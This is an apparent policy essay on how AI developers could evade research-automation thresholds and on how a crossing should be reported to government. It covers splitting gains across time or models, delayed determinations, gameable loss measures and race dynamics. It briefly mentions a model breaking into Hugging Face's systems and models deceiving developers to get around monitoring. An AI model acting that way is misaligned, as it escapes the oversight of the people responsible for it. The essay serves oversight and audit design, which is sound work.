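The word "any" prevents a developer from staying under the trigger by splitting gains across two fixed periods. Suppose Alder usually grows 9x a year, or about 1.2x a month, but grows 3x in June and 3x again in July. If the rule covered only January to June and July to December, growth would be about 7.5x in each half, and Alder would stay under the trigger. A rule that covers any six months also includes April to September, when growth is almost 19x.

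### Several models and tools

Alder can also divide an ability between models, which is a bigger problem. Suppose Alder spends 40% of its research time writing code, 30% running experiments, 20% analysing results and 10% deciding what to try next. It trains a separate model for each of the first three jobs, and each model does its job almost instantly.

Tested alone, the coding model makes research 1.7 times as fast, the experiment model 1.4 times and the analysis model 1.25 times, so none reaches 2x. Together they leave people with only a tenth of the work, which makes research ten times as fast. Multiplying the three separate results gives only about 3x, which is too low because each job is a larger share of the remaining work once the others are automated.

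A company might well build specialised models because they are cheaper to run. The loophole exists because the threshold applies to "a model". The fix is to test the whole research system as Alder's staff use it, including the software that connects the models. This is harder for an outsider than testing a single model, because the system may change every week and may not work outside Alder's own computers.

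Anthropic's July 2026 policy addresses this better in its threshold for AI research than in its publication rules. The threshold covers what Anthropic's models could do together and the company's overall rate of progress compared with a fixed past rate, so splitting gains into small steps or across specialised models would not help Anthropic stay under it. But the rules on when Anthropic must publish an analysis between its regular reports apply to individual models.

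### When the clock starts

Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research or misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This requirement applies only if those risks significantly exceed the risks of all the models it has already analysed in public.

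The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself. Suppose staff start using a model on September 1, assessors begin work on October 1 and reach their conclusion on November 15, and the company publishes its analysis on December 15. The company has met its deadline, although staff started using the model 105 days earlier.

If the company never makes a determination, its regular reports are the only remaining check. Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15 and came out on August 14, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. A model that staff began using on July 16 could go seven months without any public analysis. Even in February, Anthropic would have to include an unreleased model only if it judged the risks significantly greater than before. At a minimum, that covers a model it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company could argue that research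 is not fully autonomous if a person approves each project. The policy does require each report to review decisions made since the last report to use such models internally.

The comparison clause can catch gains split across several models, because it compares each new model with the last one Anthropic analysed in public. Suppose "significantly exceed" meant twice the risk, and Anthropic built three internal models, each 1.3 times as risky as the one before. If it had published nothing about the first two, the third would be about 2.2 times as risky as the last model analysed, and the clause would require a new analysis. If it had published a short analysis of each one, the comparison would restart every time and the clause would never require anything.

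In the second case, the public would at least have seen every step, so the clause does less harm than a trigger with the same flaw. But nobody would have had to state the total gain. An auditor can ask that every analysis include one extra line with the gain since a fixed date.

The policy also gives Anthropic a small reason not to declare that a model has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic concludes that one has, and the risk report is heavily redacted, it must get an outside review.

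### The late evaluation of 2024

In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, the only missed deadline it has disclosed. It later doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying that a three-month schedule made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. This is a good reason, because a rushed test can miss abilities that a careful one would find, but a company that only wanted to be tested less often would give the same reason.

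Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six mattered far more than missing the deadline by three days. With effective scaling of 9x a year, three days adds about 2%, while the longer interval raises the growth between tests from 1.7x to 3x. At double the normal pace, growth over six months is 9x, so a fixed interval allows more progress between tests when progress speeds up.

The 2024 policy partly avoided this problem because it also called for tests after a fourfold effective scale-up, which takes about seven and a half months at the normal pace in the example and less than four months at double that pace. The current schedule for risk reports isn't tied to progress in this way.

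Alder could count its deadlines from an event that its computers record, such as the first day on which a new model uses more than 1% of the company's research computing power. A short notice would be due within 30 days and a full analysis within 90. CAISI would receive many notices about unremarkable models, and some of the early ones would be sloppy, for the same reason Anthropic gave in 2024.

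### Internal models and flattering measures

A developer can avoid any rule that applies only at release by keeping a model in-house, and the law on unreleased models also has gaps. A company can have good reasons not to release a model. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2, the unreleased system in Anthropic's August report, might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up.

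How far ahead Model 2 looked also depended on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, the test of whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers, it was far ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic didn't bother to train it in general skills. If Anthropic had relied on the index alone, it could have argued that Model 2 was not a major advance and left it out of the report. Instead, it included the model and published the less flattering result.

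On December 4, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. An auditor should ask when staff began using each of the three models, and whether and when Anthropic made a determination about it.

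Weak testing also makes a model look less capable than it is. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small.

A measure can also come to understate progress without anyone intending it. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's SB 53 uses that number as its threshold for covering a model. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so it may still cover some of them. The number of operations wouldn't reveal whether a company trained its models more efficiently to save money or to stay under the threshold.

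### Changing the rule as the threshold nears

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

Some changes to safety standards have come shortly before the standards were applied. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that the company no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger was a large number of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this danger.

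In July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for its August report, Anthropic made its AI research threshold harder to cross. Discussions had raised the case in which AI helps research a great deal but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are shrinking. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count as a crossing, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but the change would also suit a company that hoped to avoid crossing it.

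Outsiders disagree about how objectionable Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count.

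One fix is to delay the effect of any change that makes a threshold harder to cross. Alder could apply the old wording to every model already in training, and publish verdicts under both wordings for six months. It would then sometimes have to issue a warning under a rule that everyone agreed was faulty. The warning could explain why the rule was faulty, and CAISI could judge that explanation.

### The dispute over perplexity

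A shared measure would leave developers less room to choose their own. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pre-training, before a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions.

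Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of text, and that the later methods mainly put it to use. He proposed that developers set common limits on the loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on November 30 that would also require safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

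Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The best evidence for his objections comes from loss figures OpenAI itself had published. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, compares those figures with Anthropic's capability scores for the same models.

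| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability, because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

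Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. As *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises it, a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, with almost no downside. For example, OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, so a developer trying to stay under the trigger on that test might pre-train on slightly less code and teach the missing skill later.

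A regulator could make this harder by choosing the test text and keeping it secret until training ends. The problem in Kaplan's third objection would be harder to prevent, and it requires no deception. If only pre-training is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

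Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because its November internal model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a strict limit might apply to it. Anthropic also calculated the capability scores in the table. But OpenAI's history supports the first objection without relying on those scores. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

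Such a trigger would have worked better in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz reports one researcher's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but he doubts this. He and Cotra both think perplexity is worth publishing, and Cotra calls it a natural measure for setting limits. Because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, their losses aren't directly comparable, but an auditor looking for acceleration can still compare each company with its own past.

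### Using several measures at once

Kaplan proposes instead to track loss together with a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for combining measures, because each can make up for the weaknesses of the others. For instance, a developer that makes its loss look worse will still have a high capability score.

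How much this helps depends on how many measures have to agree. Suppose there are three measures with independent errors, and each catches 90% of real crossings and falsely signals a crossing in 10% of other cases.

| Measures that must signal a crossing | Wrong signals | Real crossings caught | Caught if the developer has disabled one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Any two | 3% | 97% | 81% |
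| All three | 0.1% | 73% | None |

If all three measures must agree to set off the trigger, a developer needs to game only one to avoid it. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise, but real measures tend to go wrong together, so they would do worse than the table suggests.

Kaplan also links his plan to a proposal by Dario Amodei, under which companies would not use a model that advances the state of the art for AI research until a set number of days after its training ends. The waiting period starts when training ends, so its start doesn't depend on a company's opinion of its own model. But developers often keep training a model after they start using it, so a developer could dispute when training ended. The rule would need to define the end of training, for example as the first time anyone uses the model for something other than testing it.

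### Suspicion and proof

Nobody has proved that a developer gamed an AI research trigger, but several events could be explained either by gaming or by innocent causes. The table also includes two events involving related rules on security and computing power.

| Event | Why it could be avoidance | Innocent explanation | What would suggest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubled its testing interval after a late test (2024) | Fewer tests mean fewer chances to find a crossing | Better tests take longer | Tests that became rarer without becoming better |
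| Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first using it (2025) | The full standard was harder to meet | Insiders mattered little to the main danger | An earlier internal finding that it could not meet the full standard |
| Anthropic raised its research threshold a week before a cut-off date (2026) | The company was close to the old threshold | The old wording could cover level progress | An internal forecast that it would soon cross the old threshold |
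| Anthropic kept several strong models internal (2026) | Fewer rules apply | Danger, specialisation or rivals | A decision not to release that mentions reporting rules |
| Most Claude models used less than 10^26 operations (2026) | Some laws start at that number | Efficient training is cheaper | Training runs that stop just short of it |

Every row in the table concerns Anthropic, largely because it publishes a change log and has admitted lapses that outsiders could not have found. A developer that discloses less would leave the table empty, so an auditor shouldn't treat an empty table as evidence of a good record.

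There is also evidence against deliberate avoidance. Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed its own threshold, and Faisal reports that the company then delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. A company determined to stay under the trigger would not have declared the crossing or delayed the training.

However, crossing a voluntary threshold has fairly minor consequences for a developer. Banks avoid thresholds that bring higher capital requirements, and merging companies avoid those that could lead to a blocked deal. If Congress attached a compulsory pause to an AI research trigger, developers would have much more to gain from staying under it, and their good behaviour so far would be a poor guide to how they would act.

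Proof of intent would most likely be in internal forecasts and messages, which employees see first. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and tells its board about the reports every quarter. But in July 2026, to protect sensitive information as the company grew, it stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff still get a lightly redacted version. As a result, fewer people can compare what a report leaves out with what they have seen at work.

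## Sending the notice without speeding up rivals

Once Alder declares a crossing, it has to tell people outside the company, and any of them may pass the news on. If a rival hears it and hurries to catch up, it may take less care over safety, and the warning will then have brought the danger closer. Secrecy reduces this risk, but it keeps the news from most of the people who could act on it.

### What state law requires

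No US law in force requires a developer to report that AI has sped up its research. The closest is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

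IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, though OpenAI did so anyway. In California, the gap comes from how the law defines an incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

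Someone inside the company also has to decide whether an event must be reported. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU law, staff make that decision after investigating a possible incident. The framework covers released models, but internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An internal model that doubles the speed of research while doing what its users ask would not be covered.

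### Bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, would create a federal channel for sending such reports to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New under secretary in the Commerce Department |
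| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Would it have covered the July incident? | No | No | Probably |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Not law |

The July incident would probably have qualified because the bill counts any loss of control, even without an injury, though it does not define "loss of control." The bill's reporting period also starts earlier than the one in Anthropic's policy. A developer would have 72 hours from the time it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it could not delay the notice by putting off a formal determination.

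But even this bill has no trigger for AI research automation. It defines catastrophic risk as a model contributing to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage by helping with weapons, by committing cyberattacks or other serious crimes without human oversight, or by evading control. Faster research makes all of these more likely to happen soon, but it doesn't meet the definition itself. Alder might mention its doubling in the confidential summary of internal risks that large developers would send every three months, or it might leave it out after deciding that it wasn't a catastrophic risk.

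The AI Incident Reporting Act, apparently the House bill of June 25 described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), does have such a trigger. According to IFP, a developer would have to report even a purely internal model if, "when unprompted", it had shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The "unprompted" condition is a large loophole. Alder's staff assign its research agents their tasks, so Alder could argue that the agents have never accelerated anything unprompted.

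Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government look for the acceleration itself by directing CAISI to track how AI systems develop later AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

None of these bills is law. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August one of the act's sponsors was pushing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July text as pending in committee. By December 4 Trahan had a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, list the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as three serious proposals, but not the AI Incident Reporting Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January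 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The three leading bills would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the July text. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets of that text's clause limiting state rules. The SAFE AI Act might make a notice less important, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see an acceleration themselves. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

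A federal channel would be more likely to leak if more people used it. The July text requires the under secretary to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know, but it also lets every state's attorney general opt in to receive them. If all 50 did, and each of the 51 offices, including the under secretary's, had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

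### What rivals could learn from a leak

A leaked notice can reveal that a result is possible, who has achieved it, and how they did it. These facts do different amounts of harm, and a careful writer can include some without the others.

News that something is possible helps rivals most when they had doubted it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but hid the full reasoning and published little about the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, so it evidently did not need OpenAI's training details. It may not have needed the announcement either, since it had already been using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics.

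For AI research automation, much of this information is already public. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their work AI does. IFP argues that most or all leading developers in the United States and China already understand the industry-level technical facts, so publishing them would probably not change who is ahead. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. DeepSeek already knows that AI can speed up AI research, but learning that AI has doubled Alder's speed might convince it that a larger investment would pay off.

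A rival would benefit most from learning the method, which an official rarely needs to decide what to do. But the official needs a reason to believe the notice, and the most convincing evidence may be a chart showing which technique produced the gain. Anthropic faced this problem in the autumn when it redacted METR's assessment.

There is a well-known argument that revealing who is ahead, and by how much, can be dangerous even though it gives a rival nothing to copy.

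### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out that argument in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several developers race to build a powerful AI system, and only the first to finish counts. Each developer has a skill level c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

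A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how hostile the developers are to each other. If e is 1, the developer considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

With two developers, the winner's level of safety depends on what they know:

- If each knows only its own skill, s = c/(1 + e).
- If each knows both skill levels, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them.

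In both cases s cannot go above 1. The gap matters in the second formula because it limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader took more care than its lead allows, the other developer would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it.

Suppose μ is 2 and e is 1. Alder has a skill of 1.6, and its rival Birch has a skill of 1.2. When each knows only its own skill, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both skills become known, Alder's lead of 0.4 allows it a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60%.

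The effect reverses if Birch is far behind. With a skill of 0.4, Birch trails Alder by 1.2. Once both developers know this, Alder can take every precaution, and the risk falls from 20% to zero. If the rival is half as skilled as Alder, knowing the gap leaves the risk unchanged.

The next table averages over all the skill levels the developers might have, with the same μ and e.

| What each developer knows | Risk with two developers | Risk with three developers |
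|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% |

A developer that tests its models cannot be in the top row, so the useful comparison is between the lower two rows. Open knowledge adds nine percentage points when there are two developers, but only three points when there are three. Adding a third developer does more harm than openness. So news that a result is possible could matter more than news of who is winning, if it draws another serious competitor into the race.

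Openness can also lower the average risk, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues noticed. With two developers, knowing both skill levels cuts the risk from 56% to 42% if the rivals are less hostile and skill matters less (e is 0.5 and μ is 1). When a rival's victory would be tolerable, a developer that knows it is well behind has little reason to take risks to catch up.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager developed the point in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They dropped the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins, so a small lead could raise the chance of winning by a lot or only a little. They found that revealing capabilities leads competitors to take more risks if they turn out to be closely matched and fewer if they turn out to be far apart. The overall effect depends on how closely matched they are and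 how decisive a small lead is.

A real notice fits these models only loosely. It would tell Birch about Alder but not Alder about Birch, while the models compare cases where everyone has the same kind of knowledge. The models also leave out governments, but the notice is meant to let a government change the rules of the race. The models still give Alder a reason to report its progress against its own 2025 baseline, as its threshold does, and to leave out any estimate of its lead.

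### Clauses that depend on competitors

Two leading developers state in their policies that their actions may depend on what rivals do, so a notice from one company could lead another to lower its safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information as evidence that they are.

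Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also mentions only a rival that "releases" a system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one, so a notice about a model that Alder had never released could be enough to trigger the clause. It isn't clear whether the clause could also shorten the halt that OpenAI promises at the Critical level for self-improvement.

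The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit may be low. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 on some scale and Alder's rated 40, OpenAI could lower them to 41. If every company had a similar clause, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. The requirement for rigorous confirmation is a greater obstacle to lowering safeguards, since a rumour about a confidential notice would hardly meet it, though a public notice checked by an outside evaluator might.

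In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Appendix A makes commitments about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
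| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic has a significant lead over every competitor and is delaying a model under the commitment in the top row. Alder then announces that it has crossed an equivalent threshold. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so that commitment ends. If Alder also proves in its notice that its safeguards are strong, and the same is true of every other competitor, the commitment in the middle row applies instead. If Alder doesn't mention safeguards in the notice, neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay.

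Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that others pose, it must publish an analysis of its competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These procedural checks do not prevent Anthropic from going ahead. However, Anthropic delayed pre-training for six weeks at a time when OpenAI's claims about its own automated research made it hard to argue that no competitor was close.

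Alder can make OpenAI and Anthropic less likely to relax their policies by describing its safeguards in the notice and including evidence that an outsider has tested them. OpenAI's clause applies only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's middle commitment applies only when rivals have strong ones. Preparing this evidence would take time, and a detailed account could show attackers where the defences are weak. Alder would also have a reason to exaggerate how good its safeguards are. If they are poor, an honest notice might encourage others to lower theirs, but that would not justify withholding the facts from the government.

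### Disclosures and leaks in 2026

The fear that a notice will speed up rivals is based mostly on models and the wording of policies. Several disclosures in 2026 make it possible to look for this effect.

In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a publicly searchable store of files. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed human error in setting up its website's content management system. The draft described a model well ahead of Anthropic's earlier ones, including in cybersecurity. Rivals learned that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had built it, but they didn't learn how to build one.

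No public evidence shows that any rival sped up because of the leak. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so competitors learned of it less than two weeks early, and anything they did later could have been a response to the announcement. The leak probably came too late to explain why OpenAI's pre-training began to improve faster in early 2026, because a large training run can take three months or more.

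The leak in September was about a delay. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A rival could have reacted by relaxing or by rushing out a product while OpenAI had nothing new to offer. Anthropic released new models on November 9, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, but there is no public sign that the news changed either date.

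OpenAI deliberately disclosed its August warning about Astra, and competitors could read it too. Nobody has shown that any competitor sped up as a result.

Anthropic's declaration in November is the closest real equivalent to Alder's notice. In the following three weeks, OpenAI published its loss figures and proposed common limits on capability. Neither is an obvious move for a company trying to race, but public statements show little about how OpenAI's researchers spend their time. If OpenAI decided to train a larger model in response, outsiders might not find out until the spring.

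All of this is weak evidence that notices are safe. Developers release models so often that some release will follow any leak within weeks, and outsiders who don't know the earlier schedule can't tell whether the leak sped it up. An auditor with access to a rival could compare its release calendar and allocation of computing power just before the news with those a month later. Minutes of a meeting where staff moved a deadline and mentioned the competitor would be stronger evidence still.

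### The missing physics papers

Alder might not avoid the problem by saying nothing, because silence can also give information away. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to look for foreign reactions to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Physicists in the United States had in fact been withholding papers on fission since 1940 to keep the results from Germany.

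Flerov's letter was one of the causes of the Soviet bomb project, which started later that year. Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb. But Flerov needed only a library and some knowledge of who had been publishing what to make his inference.

A change of habit gave the project away. A company will make its rivals curious if it stops publishing its quarterly figures on automated research, or if its executives suddenly visit the Commerce Department. Alder can reduce this risk by reporting on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format, whether or not anything has happened, so that outsiders who learn it has filed a report learn nothing else. The quarterly summaries in the FRONTIER Act would work this way, but a 72-hour incident report would not, because companies file one only when something has gone wrong.

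A fixed schedule delays the notice. If Alder crossed its threshold the day after a quarterly filing, the government might not learn of it for three months. That is more than a third of the interval between double and tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' central case. Monthly filings would limit the delay to about a month, but officials would receive 12 reports a year from every developer, nearly all of them uneventful, and might stop reading them closely.

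### The risk of sabotage

A foreign government might respond to a notice by trying to stop the research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect the threat to deter reckless projects and so keep the peace. This deterrence requires each state to judge correctly how far the others have got, and a notice leaked without context could lead a state to attack too early.

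A saboteur gains most by acting before the other side gains a large lead, so a forecast that Alder's progress will be ten times faster by next summer also sets a deadline for an attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it was loaded with fuel, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. The raid may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that it pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme.

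Keeping the notice from the public gives only limited protection against speeding up rivals. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI companies for signs of imminent danger, and expects foreign services to become more interested in American companies' research. A government that learned of a crossing through espionage might be more alarmed than one that read about it in a press release, because it would also know that someone had tried to hide it. But a public notice could reach terrorist groups and governments without good spies.

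Some details help a saboteur much more than they help an official, so Alder could leave out which data centre runs its research agents. It could also tighten its security before sending the notice. If that took a week, the delay would be short compared with the months that declarations have taken so far. But Alder could use unfinished security work as an excuse for never sending the notice, so it would need to set the length of the delay in advance.

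### Confidential or public

If the notice is confidential, Alder can include more evidence, send it earlier and admit more doubt, because it doesn't have to worry about how customers or investors will react. The government also gets some time to think before rivals and the press find out. But only the recipients can respond, and they may choose not to.

Public disclosures have already prompted legislators to act, though the results so far are only bills. Trahan, who had been negotiating with Obernolte over a federal AI bill, credited the announcement of Mythos with moving her to support one, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the resulting draft, which the two released in June, before the FRONTIER Act. According to Kelley, the August push for containment language followed OpenAI's disclosure of the July incident. The Self-Improving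 AI Monitoring Act was a direct response to the employees' public letter. A confidential report to one office in the Commerce Department would not have reached these legislators.

A developer may not be able to keep a crossing secret. The duty to tell investors about material risks, which applied to Anthropic's prospectus in November, continues in similar form once a company's shares trade publicly. A developer that judged a crossing important enough to report to the government would have trouble explaining why its shareholders did not need to know.

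IFP generally recommends public disclosure, except for particularly sensitive information, which should go only to the US government. It would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management and leave most facts about automated research to voluntary publication. That seems roughly right. A bare public notice could plausibly do harm by speeding up rivals, but nobody has observed this, while the benefits of publicity are visible. The case for keeping methods secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the notice secret.

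Alder could therefore split its notice. The public part might read:

> On May 12 our outside evaluator found that our research had crossed the threshold we published in January. We have paused the use of new models for research while the evaluator tests our safeguards. It will publish the results by June 11.

The notice gives no estimate of Alder's lead, no technique and no location, and it mentions safeguards so that competitors cannot assume there are none. A confidential annex would give CAISI the measurements, the probable cause of the speed-up and Alder's forecast for the next six months.

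The split fails if the result reveals the method. If everyone in the field knew that Alder was the only company trying a particular kind of training, they would know what to copy once they heard it had succeeded. Alder would also decide which facts were too sensitive to publish, so it could hide embarrassing ones in the annex. The July text of the US House of Representatives bill addresses this for published reports. A developer may redact them for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, but it must publicly explain each redaction and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. That helps only if someone in the under secretary's office has the time and knowledge to compare the two versions.

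## Making sure the government can interpret the warning

Alder's confidential annex contains a forecast, and a company in a hurry might write it like this:

> We expect AI progress to double, with moderate confidence.

The CAISI official who opens the annex has to brief the Commerce Secretary that afternoon. She cannot tell from this sentence whether "progress" means Alder's own or the whole industry's, whether doubling means a scale-up of 18x or 81x a year, or when the doubling will happen.

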